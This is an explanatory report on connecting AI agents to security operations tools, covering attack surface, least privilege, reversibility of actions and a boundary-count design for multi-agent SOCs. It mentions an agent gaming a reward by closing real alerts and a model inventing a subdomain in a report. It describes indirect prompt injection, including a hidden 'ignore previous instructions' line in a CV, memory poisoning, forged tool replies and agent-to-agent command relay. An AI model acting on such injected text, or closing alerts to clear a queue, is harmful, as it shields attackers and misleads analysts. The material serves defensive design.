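# Connecting AI agents to security tools: integration complexity, attack surface and missing interface standards

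## Security tools and what changes when an AI agent is connected to them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts use a security tool stack, a set of products for searching logs, monitoring computers, managing accounts, filtering mail and keeping records. Each product has its own interface, accounts and settings. SOCs have begun to connect AI agents to these products. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, without a human directing each step. A connector is the software and credentials that let an agent call one tool. Connectors are often built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used common format for linking language models to tools and data.

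A connector saves an analyst from copying values between screens, but it also links an AI agent that reads untrusted text to a product that can cut a laptop off the network or lock an employee out. How much this matters depends on what the products do, so this section follows one alert as an example.

### From alert to closed ticket

Security tools produce logs, alerts and measurements, together called telemetry. The SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from across the organisation, checks them against rules and raises an alert when records match. Analysts also search it by hand, in a query language that generally differs between products (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, 2025). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes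 three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 sees the alert first and decides whether it deserves more work, Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 passes up, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and does forensics. The security operations centre (SOC) is often separate from the staff who run the systems. *To SOC or not to SOC?* (David S, 2023), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this a separation of duties, in which the people who manage a service do not also police its logs.

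*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real alert from the university SOC where two of the researchers worked as analysts for about fourteen months. A computer on the university network had contacted an address under trycloudflare.com, a service that makes a machine inside a network reachable from outside. The address fitted the service's default pattern of four common words joined by hyphens. At least one known attack group uses such tunnels to control machines it has broken into, but it is also ordinary for a student on a university network to set one up.

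The analyst receives the alert as a ticket, which records who is working on the case, what they found and what they decided. The analyst looks up the outside address in a threat feed, a service that lists addresses, domains and files seen in earlier attacks, then searches the SIEM to find which internal address contacted it. Another lookup identifies the device at that internal address, and a device register lists its owner. The analyst then judges whether the alert points to an intrusion, writes a closing report and closes the ticket. None of these systems exchanges data with the others, so Banstola and colleagues call the analyst "the integration layer". The analyst spends much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and a small fraction of the time making the judgement.

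Analysts use other tools to respond once they know an attack is real. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each computer, reports which programs start and with what commands, and can isolate the computer from the network. The identity system holds the organisation's accounts and controls what each can access. Disabling an account shuts out its owner and anyone who has stolen the password. The mail gateway filters incoming messages, and many gateways also let an analyst remove a message from mailboxes after delivery.

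Alert volume makes automation attractive. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation, reports thousands of raw alerts a day in the SOC it examined, with hundreds of high-priority alerts left after filtering. In its user study, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 200 alerts would take 50 hours of work a day. Analysts spend nearly all of that time on false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

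### Fixed procedures and agents

SOCs already automate part of this work with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which runs response procedures across several tools. An engineer writes each procedure, or playbook, in advance. A playbook for a suspicious email might extract the links from the message, look each one up in the threat feed and, if the feed lists any of them as malicious, delete the message from every mailbox and open a ticket. If the feed lists none, the playbook sends the message to an analyst. The message's contents can determine which branch the software takes but, barring a programming flaw, cannot add a step to the playbook.

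Fixed automation can still do damage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists system quarantine, traffic blocking and credential revocation among its examples of automated responses, and warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident and disrupt services. But a person can read the playbook before it runs and list every action it can take.

An agent has no such script. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) breaks an agent's work into a loop of eight stages, three of which cover tool use: the model selects an action, the surrounding software executes it, and the model reads the result. The result becomes part of the text from which the model selects its next action, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer. *AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a proposed security design for SOC agents,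 uses suspected data theft as its example. The investigator searches the SIEM for unusual network traffic, uses the EDR to find which programs caused it, checks the outside addresses against threat intelligence and looks up how important the affected machine is. Each result shapes the next query. A playbook is poorly suited to this because its author would have to anticipate every path the investigation could take. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in monitoring, between systems that test predefined data against fixed thresholds and agents that widen the search to related users, machines or network flows when something looks wrong.

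Mitra and colleagues do not recommend agents for every task. In their view, blocking an address or isolating a host should work the same way every time, and adaptive planning adds nothing. That leaves room for a mixed arrangement in which an agent investigates and a fixed procedure carries out the response.

The university researchers built an investigating agent of this kind, and analysts reused at least part of its draft in most of their closing reports. One of its mistakes shows that a stray reference in an alert can lead to a tool call and a wrong verdict, even when no attacker is trying to mislead the agent. The alert reported that a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that tells a computer its own public internet address. Password-stealing malware also uses such services, so the alert included a link to a page about one malicious file as background documentation. Nothing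 connected the file to this computer, but the agent looked it up anyway. It then drafted a report that treated the malware as present on the machine, while also stating that it had found no matching program activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

The mistake did little harm because Banstola and colleagues had limited the agent to a fixed set of read-only functions. It could not close a ticket, disable an account or alter any monitored system, so a bad run led only to "a wasted investigation". Shahriar and colleagues grade an agent's authority to act on four levels. A Level 0 system only recommends, a Level 1 system assists a human operator, a Level 2 system carries out parts of a workflow but needs approval at critical points, and a Level 3 system works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The same model can be used in a Level 1 assistant or a Level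 3 agent, depending on what the people who connect it allow it to do. The survey finds that builders of defensive agents often keep a human approval step.

### Five terms from computer security

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or take data out. A company that sets up a mailbox for reports of suspicious email adds one such point, because anyone who knows the address can send text to the security operations center (SOC).

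A trust boundary is a point where one component accepts input from another and should check it. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program treats as trustworthy on the other. In its example, a website stores the username from a web request in the visitor's session before checking that the visitor has logged in. Code that runs later may then treat that username as verified.

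Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if its operator had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Developers can reliably prevent older injection attacks, for instance by sending a database its commands and data through separate channels so that it never executes the data. A language model has no separate channels, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate this vulnerability and should design systems to limit the damage.

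A confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The user could not have written to that file, but the compiler could, and it overwrote the records. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to keep them apart. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it but "became wrong" when somebody granted the extra permission, and the same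 can happen to a working agent when a SOC gives it one more tool.

Least privilege is the rule that an account should have only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry explicitly applies the rule to processes acting on behalf of users, which include agents. An agent that only searches logs should use an account that can search logs but not delete them.

### Why security tools are a special case

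Many agents read text from strangers, including assistants that sort a sales team's mail, but a larger share of what a SOC agent reads comes from attackers because it examines what they leave behind: their emails, programs, typed commands and domain names. Mitra and colleagues give this as the first of two reasons for treating security work separately. The triage agent routinely receives text from an attacker who sets off an alert, whereas an attacker who wants to reach a company's invoicing agent has to find a channel into it.

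Their other reason is what the agent may control. If an attacker takes over an invoicing agent, it pays the wrong bill and an accountant eventually notices. A SOC agent may be able to close the alert that would have exposed the intrusion, and then, in the paper's words, it "actively shields the adversary". A wrongly closed alert also looks like a finished investigation, which gives the next analyst a reason not to look again. David C suggests judging the danger of any agent with tools by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. That might mean some embarrassing emails for a sales assistant, but for an agent that can disable accounts it includes locking out the people who would respond to the attack.

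Both reasons are based on how such systems work, so they show what an attacker could attempt but give little evidence of how often an attempt would succeed.

### One agent, six tools

In an invented example, a company connects one triage agent to six tools. Outsiders can write to four of the agent's inputs, and the agent can take four state-changing actions, which alter a system rather than only read from it.

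| Tool | What the agent reads | Text an outsider can write | State-changing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIEM | Logs from across the company | Log fields, such as the username in a failed login | None |
| EDR | Activity on each computer | Process names and command lines | Isolate a host |
| Identity system | Accounts, permissions, sign-ins | None | Disable an account |
| Mail gateway | Messages and attachments | Mail text | Delete a message |
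| Ticketing system | Alerts, staff reports, case notes | Tickets, such as those created from incoming mail | Close an alert |
| Threat feed | Known malicious addresses, domains and files | None | None |

The entries for the threat feed and the identity system are simplified. A careless feed supplier could pass on false data, and an intruder who already has an account could edit that account's details.

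Suppose the EDR raises an alert because an accountant's laptop has started an unfamiliar script. The agent reads the script's command line in the EDR, finds the email that carried it in the mail gateway and checks the sender's domain in the threat feed. It then searches the SIEM for other machines that contacted the domain, and checks the identity system for sign-ins to the accountant's account from new locations. The results all indicate an attack, so the agent isolates the laptop, disables the account, deletes the same email from other mailboxes and closes the alert with a report. A good analyst would have done much the same, more slowly. But three of the five lookups returned text the attacker had chosen: the command line, the email and the domain name in the logs. All three were in the model's input when it chose these actions.

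Connecting the agent can harm the company in three ways, most directly by giving attackers more entry points. A sentence hidden in an email, which could previously at worst deceive the person who read it, may now influence a program that can disable accounts.

The connectors also increase the risk of wrong settings, which can occur without an attacker. Each of the six has credentials, a list of permitted functions and a destination for its data. If an engineer in a hurry gives the EDR connector an administrator's account because the narrower role kept failing, the agent still works, and its daily output doesn't reveal the mistake.

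Weakened controls are the harm that is hardest to notice. A security control is a safeguard already in place, such as an approval rule, an access limit or an audit log. For example, the company may require a second analyst to approve every account closure and enforce that rule inside its SOAR software. If the agent calls the identity system directly, it bypasses that software, so the rule never runs even though it still appears in the policy.

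## Deciding which security work to give an agent

Before the company accepts the risks of connecting the six-tool agent, it needs evidence that an agent helps and a way to choose the agent's tasks.

### Why SOCs want agents

The usual argument for using an agent is the volume of alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of theirs. Other counts are much lower. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners published by the vendor Prophet Security, found a median of roughly 100 alerts a day. The mean was close to 1,000 because a few very large organisations pulled it up. Even 100 alerts, at 15 minutes each, fill about three full shifts. But a SOC with that many alerts might gain as much from fixing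 the detection rules that produce most of its false alarms as from using an agent.

Scattered context is harder to fix that way. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They complained about uncorrelated alerts, tools that did not work together and too little context, though the most common answer was a lack of skilled staff.

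Alerts also wait in a queue, and an attacker can keep using a stolen account until somebody reads the alert and disables the account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance for heads of security, bases much of its case for AI on this delay. Attackers now use AI to find flaws and build attack tools faster, which leaves defenders less time to react.

### Evidence from a working SOC

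The most detailed evidence of benefit comes from the university SOC described earlier, which employed 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, two full-time analysts and two managers. The two researchers who worked there as analysts took notes on how analysts spent their time, then built the read-only agent and tried it on their own tickets. They offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. Six analysts chose to use it, on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. For each ticket, Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's draft with the analyst's final report.

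The analysts used the agent to collect evidence and write it up, and relied on it much less for judgement. They kept some or all of the draft text on 91% of tickets, but agreed with the agent's verdict on only 67%. They deleted the agent's recommended action and filed the report with no action on 34 tickets, all of them among the 70 that the agent had judged "uncertain" or "malicious". In two of those cases, somebody had already taken the action. The analysts never added an action that the agent had left out. An agent with permission to carry out its own recommendations would have made many changes that these analysts did not want.

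Many of the disagreements arose because the agent lacked local knowledge. It marked 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the tunnelling service from the earlier example, and none of the agent's tools could show how ordinary its use was on this network. The analysts' decisions are an imperfect standard because they read the agent's draft before deciding.

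Adoption depended on how quickly an analyst could check the draft. In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three tickets. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages behind each lookup, which the text-only model could not have invented. Analysts used the agent on the other 105 tickets after that. In the last four weeks, they used it on about 48% of the SOC's tickets. The researchers made other changes over the same period, so the screenshots may not explain the whole rise.

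The estimate that the agent saves 30% to 50% of the time is weak. The software recorded how long tickets took with the agent, including interruptions, but the researchers had only the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without it.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel alert |
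| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

A5 reported saving ten minutes a ticket, but the record is consistent with no saving. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have chosen ones that suited it.

In an earlier test, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with an early version of the agent, which they had built themselves. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, their workshop paper of February 2026, reports about 40% less time with the agent, though the totals of their timings give about 36%. The saving depended heavily on which method came first. The agent cut the time by 56% on the four tickets they first worked by hand, but by only 4% on the four where the agent went first, or 19% without one ticket whose contents they had to decode manually. Whoever handles a ticket a second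 time already knows the answer, so the true saving probably lies between the results for the two groups.

One of their tickets shows how a wrong verdict could take a working web server offline if the agent had permission to isolate machines. An alert warned of a possible attack on the server's database through a function called REVERSE. The agent classed the traffic as malicious and recommended isolating the server and blocking the outside address. When the analyst told it to look at the actual traffic, the agent found a request, probably from an automated crawler, for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and changed its verdict.

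A test by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found larger gains with a commercial agent from Dropzone AI. Analysts using the agent finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and with 22% to 29% higher accuracy. The test covered only one product, and a SOC with different tools and alerts should expect different numbers.

### What integration cost

Banstola and colleagues describe some of the integration work but do not give its cost. They had to connect a ticketing system, two log sources, the university's own registers of addresses and devices, and several outside threat services. Each of the agent's fixed functions also had to check the model's input before running. They installed a language model on a machine inside the SOC so that names and internal addresses would not leave the university. They built the screenshot tool and rewrote the default instructions when analysts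 wanted a different report layout.

Even then, the tools returned nothing on 12 tickets, and the analyst had to identify the device, the user or the content by hand. Another SOC cannot simply copy the result, because the researchers withheld the code. They did so because it shows which sources the original SOC checks for which alerts, and therefore where its detection stops.

In Kohgadai's survey, 46% of the teams that built their own AI tooling had scrapped or replaced it. Prophet Security benefits from that finding because it sells a ready-made alternative, but the figure is still a reason to budget for maintaining the tooling as well as building it.

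### How many SOCs use agents

Adoption figures differ widely because the surveys measure different things. In Crowley's survey, the closest to an independent source, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of their SOC's work. Crowley gives no separate figure for agents. Gartner, a market research company, found in 2025 that 42% of cybersecurity leaders were piloting or using AI agents for threat detection and response, according to MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025). A year later, Gartner put the market penetration of stand-alone SOC agents at only 1% to 5%, according to Dropzone AI (2026). Both Gartner figures can be right, since the first includes pilots and may include agents built into existing products, but neither measures the share of SOCs with an agent working on live alerts.

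The growing use of agents has not brought SOCs much satisfaction so far. SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for measuring how mature a SOC is, surveyed roughly 200 SOCs and found that use of agents rose 118% in a year (The Hacker News, 2026). About 10% of respondents had gained excellent value from AI of any kind, 19% good value and the remaining 71% some or none. The article reporting the survey comes from Conifers, which sells software that links AI across security tools. Conifers attributes the poor results to AI features that work inside one product and share nothing with the next. This explanation is plausible and matches what the university researchers saw before they built their agent, but the article gives no figures showing that the satisfied SOCs had linked their tools.

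### What governments advise

The most cautious official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 and written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and warn against ever giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider dropping or simplifying a repetitive task before automating it. The table shows how their five categories of risk apply to the six-tool agent.

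| Risk category | What it covers | Example in the six-tool SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access, or an attacker who steals or imitates the agent's identity | The EDR connector uses an administrator's account |
| Design and configuration | Insecure choices made during setup | The connector checks permissions at start-up and never again |
| Behaviour | Unintended shortcuts, deception, or obedience to an attacker's instructions | An agent rewarded for clearing the queue closes real alerts |
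| Structural | Failures that spread between connected agents, tools and data | A false entry in the threat feed leads to a string of isolated laptops |
| Accountability | Decisions that nobody can trace or explain afterwards | Nobody can establish why the agent disabled an account |

The Directorate's own paper on cyber defence is more favourable. It recommends using AI to correlate alerts, explain incidents and propose ways to contain them. It also accepts AI running several response playbooks in parallel "at machine speed" during a surge, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions.

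The two documents conflict most over data. Taken literally, "non-sensitive" in the joint guidance rules out almost everything in a SOC. Logs record who signed in and where, the EDR records what employees run, and the mail gateway holds their correspondence. Even the read-only university agent looked up the owners of devices. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts in its own paper that many defensive uses involve sensitive operational information, and asks organisations to restrict access, check outputs and keep records. A SOC can hardly connect an agent without departing from the joint guidance, so if it does connect one, it should record the departure and the reason for it.

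The documents disagree much less about actions. The six agencies want a person to approve anything with high impact, and they allow an organisation to extend an agent's autonomy in stages. In its own paper, the Directorate would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also asks for human approval of state-changing actions, which seems to forbid an agent from taking them autonomously, unless approving a type of action in advance counts as approval. The documents also differ in scope. The joint guidance covers agents in any line of work, including procurement and customer support, whereas the Directorate's paper covers many kinds of AI but only in defence, and refers readers to the joint guidance on using agents.

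Supporters of faster response can reply that caution is also risky, because ransomware may spread to more of the company's machines while a request to isolate a laptop waits for approval. The Directorate makes a similar argument based on attackers' growing speed, but gives no figures for how fast attacks spread or how much time AI would save.

The reply is strongest for containment, because restoring a laptop to the network is usually easier than recovering its encrypted files. It is weaker as an argument for agents in particular, because a SOAR playbook can also isolate a laptop within seconds of an alert and is more predictable. Much of the delay also comes earlier, while somebody collects the evidence, and an agent can shorten that step with only read access.

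### Sorting tasks into four levels

The joint guidance calls for organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but does not include a scale. The four-level scale below puts reversibility first because a SOC can usually work out how to undo an action before it has any record of how often the agent errs.

| Level | Actions in the six-tool example | Who decides |
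|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search the SIEM, read EDR activity, accounts and mail, look up a domain in the threat feed | The agent |
| Write to a case file | Add notes or a draft report to a ticket | The agent, which labels its text as machine-written |
| Reversible change | Isolate one employee's laptop, disable one ordinary account, quarantine one message | The agent, within limits that a person has approved |
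| Change that is hard to reverse | Isolate a server that other systems need, disable an administrator's account, delete a message permanently, close an alert that nobody will review | A person, every time |

A SOC can place its own tasks on this scale in five steps.

1. List the functions that each connector offers, since one tool can span several levels. A mail connector may be able both to quarantine a message and to erase it.
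2. Write down what each function alters. If it alters nothing, it is read only. If it alters only the notes on a case, it belongs on the second level.
3. For every other function, record who could undo it, how long that would take and what would stay lost afterwards. If nobody has ever tested the undo, treat the change as hard to reverse.
4. Ask the same questions about the largest number of targets that the agent could reach in one run, and about the worst time for it to happen. If the answers are unacceptable, move the function up a level or cap its use.
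5. Enforce the result outside the model, through the permissions on the agent's account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and never the agent.

The lower levels also carry risks. A read-only agent can still reveal an investigation by sending a file or an internal address to an outside lookup service. A draft report can mislead the next reader. On one university ticket, the agent listed a suspicious subdomain that wasn't in the alert or any lookup, which the analyst discovered only by asking where it came from. If the analyst hadn't asked, a colleague might have spent an hour searching the logs for a subdomain the model had made up.

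Closing an alert is the hardest action to assign to a level. It is technically the easiest to undo, because anyone can reopen a ticket, but once an alert is closed, nobody has a reason to reopen it. Closing a low-severity alert can count as reversible if analysts regularly re-examine a sample of the agent's closures, soon enough to catch an intruder before they get far. Without such a review, it belongs on the top level. Requiring a person to approve every action on that level also creates a queue, which causes its own problems.

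### When a reversible change stops being reversible

Whether a change is reversible depends on when the agent makes it as well as which function it uses. If the agent wrongly isolates the accountant's laptop on a quiet morning, an analyst notices and reconnects it, and the company has lost an hour of one person's work. If this happens during the monthly payroll run, wages go out late, and reconnecting the laptop does not undo the delay.

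Scale also makes an action harder to undo. Reconnecting one laptop takes a click, but after the agent has isolated 2,000, someone must work out which are infected before releasing any. If the 2,000 include the computers analysts use to operate the EDR, the SOC also loses its normal way of undoing the mistake.

The largest demonstration of this problem was a faulty software update, with no AI or attacker involved. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update containing detection data to Windows computers around the world that ran Falcon, its EDR product. The update made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory it should not have. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike had an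 automated check for such files, but a bug in the check let this one through. The company also released files of this type to all its customers at once, without first testing them on a small group.

Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. This did little for computers that could not stay running long enough to download a correction. On many of these, technicians had to start the computer in recovery mode, enter a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and delete the file by hand. This took minutes per computer, which added up to days for a large organisation. CrowdStrike later began to release such updates in stages.

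An agent that isolates computers through an EDR would use the same kind of software, with the same reach across the company. It would not crash computers in this way, but it could repeat a wrong decision on every machine before anyone had looked at the first. An attacker who learned what triggers an isolation could also set one off.

The company in the example could therefore let the agent isolate at most five laptops an hour and no servers. The EDR connector would enforce these limits regardless of what the model requested. The company could also have each isolation expire after four hours unless an analyst extended it, though this would reconnect an infected laptop if nobody had looked at it by then. In a ransomware outbreak, more laptops could be infected after the agent reached its hourly cap, so the company would also need someone on call with the authority to raise it.

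## Mapping the connections and counting the ways in

An hourly cap limits how many laptops the agent can isolate. To see who could influence which laptops it chooses, the company also needs a map of everything that passes text or commands to anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to model threats before deploying an agent and to apply security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, which requires listing those places first.

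### Drawing the map

An engineer starts the map by listing the agents, tools, data stores and outside feeds. The company in the example has one agent and six tools, and its data stores include the SIEM's logs and the notes in the ticketing system. Its outside feeds include the threat feed and, less obviously, everyone who can email the company. The engineer then draws an arrow wherever one component accepts input from another. Beside each arrow, the engineer notes who can write the input, what it could lead the receiver to do, and what checks it on arrival. The note beside the arrow from the mail gateway to the agent might read "anyone with an email address; any action the agent can take; no check".

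Some arrows are easy to miss. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists the main boundaries in these systems, including the ones between memory and a later session and between a software registry and a developer. The memory boundary matters in the example because the agent writes case notes and may read them again. If it copies a sentence from a hostile email into a note and reads the note the following week, the sentence will look like part of the company's own records. The registry boundary matters if an engineer downloads a connector from a public site.

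The engineer also has to decide which components to trust. In *SoK*, a review of the attack surface of AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) trusts only a few components, whose failure would undermine the whole system. These include the model and its standing instructions, the software that executes tool calls, and the store of credentials. Tool outputs are untrusted, so the agent should not trust even a reply from the company's own SIEM, which repeats whatever an attacker typed into a login form. Dehghantanha also treats the model's output as untrusted, even though the model itself is trusted, so the surrounding software must check each command before running it.

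### From 200 boundaries to 56

AgenticCyOps, a March 2026 paper by Mitra and colleagues at the University of Alabama, counts the connections in a design for a whole SOC. The design has four agents. Monitor triages alerts, Analyze investigates them, Admin contains the attack and repairs the damage, and Report writes up the incident and updates the detection rules. The agents share 16 tools and 12 data stores, and 12 outside feeds supply the stores with information such as vulnerability notices.

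The researchers compared their design with a "flat" system, in which every agent can message every other agent and use every tool and store.

| Boundary | Flat system | AgenticCyOps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's request to a tool | 4 × 16 = 64 | 16 |
| Agent's access to a store | 4 × 12 = 48 | 16 |
| Message from one agent to another | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 |
| Tool's response to an agent | 16 × 4 = 64 | 16 |
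| Outside feed into a store | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 56 |

AgenticCyOps gives each tool to only one agent: four to Monitor, three to Analyze, five to Admin and four to Report. Each agent can reach four stores. The agents pass work in one direction, from Monitor to Analyze to Admin to Report and back to Monitor, and every handoff goes through a central coordinator called the Host. These restrictions remove 144 of the 200 boundaries, or 72%.

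A flat system with A agents, T tools, M stores and F feeds has 2AT + AM + A(A − 1) + F boundaries. A fifth agent would add 52 boundaries to the flat system, 32 of them for requests to tools and the tools' responses. The product AT is the number of separate connectors a SOC might have to build if its agents and tools shared no standard.

The formula includes a factor of two because a request and its response carry different risks. Suppose the Analyze agent searches the SIEM for failed logins. The agent has permission to search and the query is harmless, so the SIEM should accept it. But one of the usernames in the response is a sentence addressed to the model, which an attacker typed into the login form. Checking the agent's permission to search would not catch that sentence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that a two-way connection lets a tool send "potentially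 arbitrary instructions back to the LLM".

Mitra and colleagues count each agent's access to a store once, although by the same reasoning they should also count the text the store returns when an agent reads it. Counting those replies would raise the totals to 248 and 72. The percentage would barely change, but an engineer who copied the method would leave arrows off the map.

### Five design principles

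AgenticCyOps rests on five principles, three for tools and two for shared memory. The table applies them to the six-tool company.

| Principle | What it requires | Example in the six-tool SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised interfaces | Agents use only tools from an approved catalogue, with signed descriptions that show where each tool came from | The agent cannot call a mail connector that an employee found online |
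| Capability scoping | Each agent gets only the functions its task needs, with extra rights granted briefly and after approval | An investigating agent can look up an account but not disable it |
| Verified execution | Something other than the agent checks each proposed action before it runs | A separate program rejects any request to isolate a server |
| Memory integrity and synchronisation | Software filters what agents write to shared stores and keeps earlier versions | A note calling a domain harmless needs supporting evidence |
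| Access control with data isolation | Stores are divided by task and sensitivity | An agent that writes monthly reports cannot open mailboxes |

Capability scoping removes 96 boundaries, data isolation 40 and one-way handoffs eight, for a total of 144. Authorised interfaces, verified execution and memory integrity remove none, but provide most of the checks on the 56 that remain. Mitra and colleagues define a trust boundary as a place where a component accepts input without independent verification. All 56 have at least one check in the design, so on a strict reading none of them should count. They are more useful as a list of places where a check has to work than as a total.

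### Four attacks on paper

The researchers traced four attacks through the design and marked where it would stop each one.

Tool redirection starts with hostile text in an alert. The Monitor agent reads it and requests more privileges from the identity system, and the attacker uses those privileges to reach the Admin agent's tools. In AgenticCyOps, the Host rejects the request because the identity system is not on Monitor's list of tools. This protection is convincing because it works even if the text has completely fooled the model. But it blocks only the direct path. Monitor can still pass a misleading account of the alert to Analyze, which reports to Admin, and Admin is allowed to use the identity system.

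In the memory-poisoning attack, an attacker who already controls the Analyze agent writes a false explanation of an incident to a shared store. The Admin agent acts on it and repairs the wrong thing, leaving the attacker in place. The system is designed to compare the explanation with the evidence before saving it, so the attack should fail at its first step. That depends on how good the comparison is, and the attacker may have written some of the evidence. The paper's access list also doesn't allow Admin to read that store, so the false explanation would more plausibly reach Admin through the direct handoff from Analyze, where a separate validation step would have to catch it.

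In the forged-response attack, an intruder intercepts a tool's reply and replaces it with an instruction to delete a firewall rule. The Host should detect the forgery by checking the reply's signature, and several agents must agree before any destructive action runs. A signature can show that a reply came from the right server unaltered, but it doesn't protect against a genuine reply that contains an attacker's text, like the username in the SIEM example.

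The design only partly stops the remaining attack, which spreads to other organisations. The Report agent leaks details of an incident, then adds false entries to a threat feed that the SOC shares with its partners. When the partners load these entries, their systems start raising alarms about harmless traffic. AgenticCyOps reduces the leak by letting Report read only summaries written after the incident, and it accepts outgoing entries only in an approved format. But a correctly formatted entry can still be false. For example, it could list the address of a widely used payroll service, and a partner that blocked the address might be unable to pay its staff. Only the partner can check entries on arrival, and the sender has no control over the partner's software. The six-tool company faces the same risk whenever it loads its own threat feed.

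Mitra and colleagues chose the four attacks to cover different parts of the design, so stopping three of them does not imply a 75% success rate against attacks in general.

### How much the 72% means

Counting is an established way to compare attack surfaces. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" to judge whether one version is more secure than another. The result depends heavily on the version chosen for comparison. With four agents, giving each tool to one agent instead of all four cuts the tool boundaries by 75%, regardless of what the tools do. But few SOCs would give every tool to all four agents, because that would let a report-writing agent change the firewall.

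Under the paper's rules, a single agent with unrestricted access to all 16 tools, 12 stores and 12 feeds would have 16 boundaries for requests, 12 for stores, none for other agents, 16 for responses and 12 for feeds. The total is 56, the same as for AgenticCyOps, even though one hostile email could reach everything the SOC owns in the single-agent design.

The cut in outside feeds is also smaller than it looks, because all 12 suppliers can still send data. Of the eight feeds marked as eliminated, seven share another feed's way in, and the eighth, from the vulnerability scanners, goes through Monitor's tools. Sharing a way in is useful because one filter can inspect everything that passes through it. But if all 12 suppliers were counted, the restricted total would be 64 and the reduction 68%.

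The boundaries also differ in how dangerous they are, but the count treats Report's connection to a dashboard the same as Admin's connection to the identity system. Handoffs between agents may need the closest attention. In the tests for *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it, including models that had refused the same command when it came from a user or a retrieved document. Those models are now old, and current ones may be more careful, but the result is a good reason to examine the handoff from Analyze to Admin closely.

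The researchers acknowledge that the Host is a single point of failure. Every handoff goes through it, so an attacker who controls it can get around most of the checks, and a crash would stop all four agents. Yet the count leaves out the Host, the validators and the separate agent that manages memory. The six-tool company should include these components on its map, since each one also accepts input.

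Mitra and colleagues analysed the structure of the design but did not attack a working system or measure how much delay the checks would add. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a different system, in which several agents propose actions and a controller decides which to run. The probability of compromise was 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven agents when the controller ran any action that any of them proposed.

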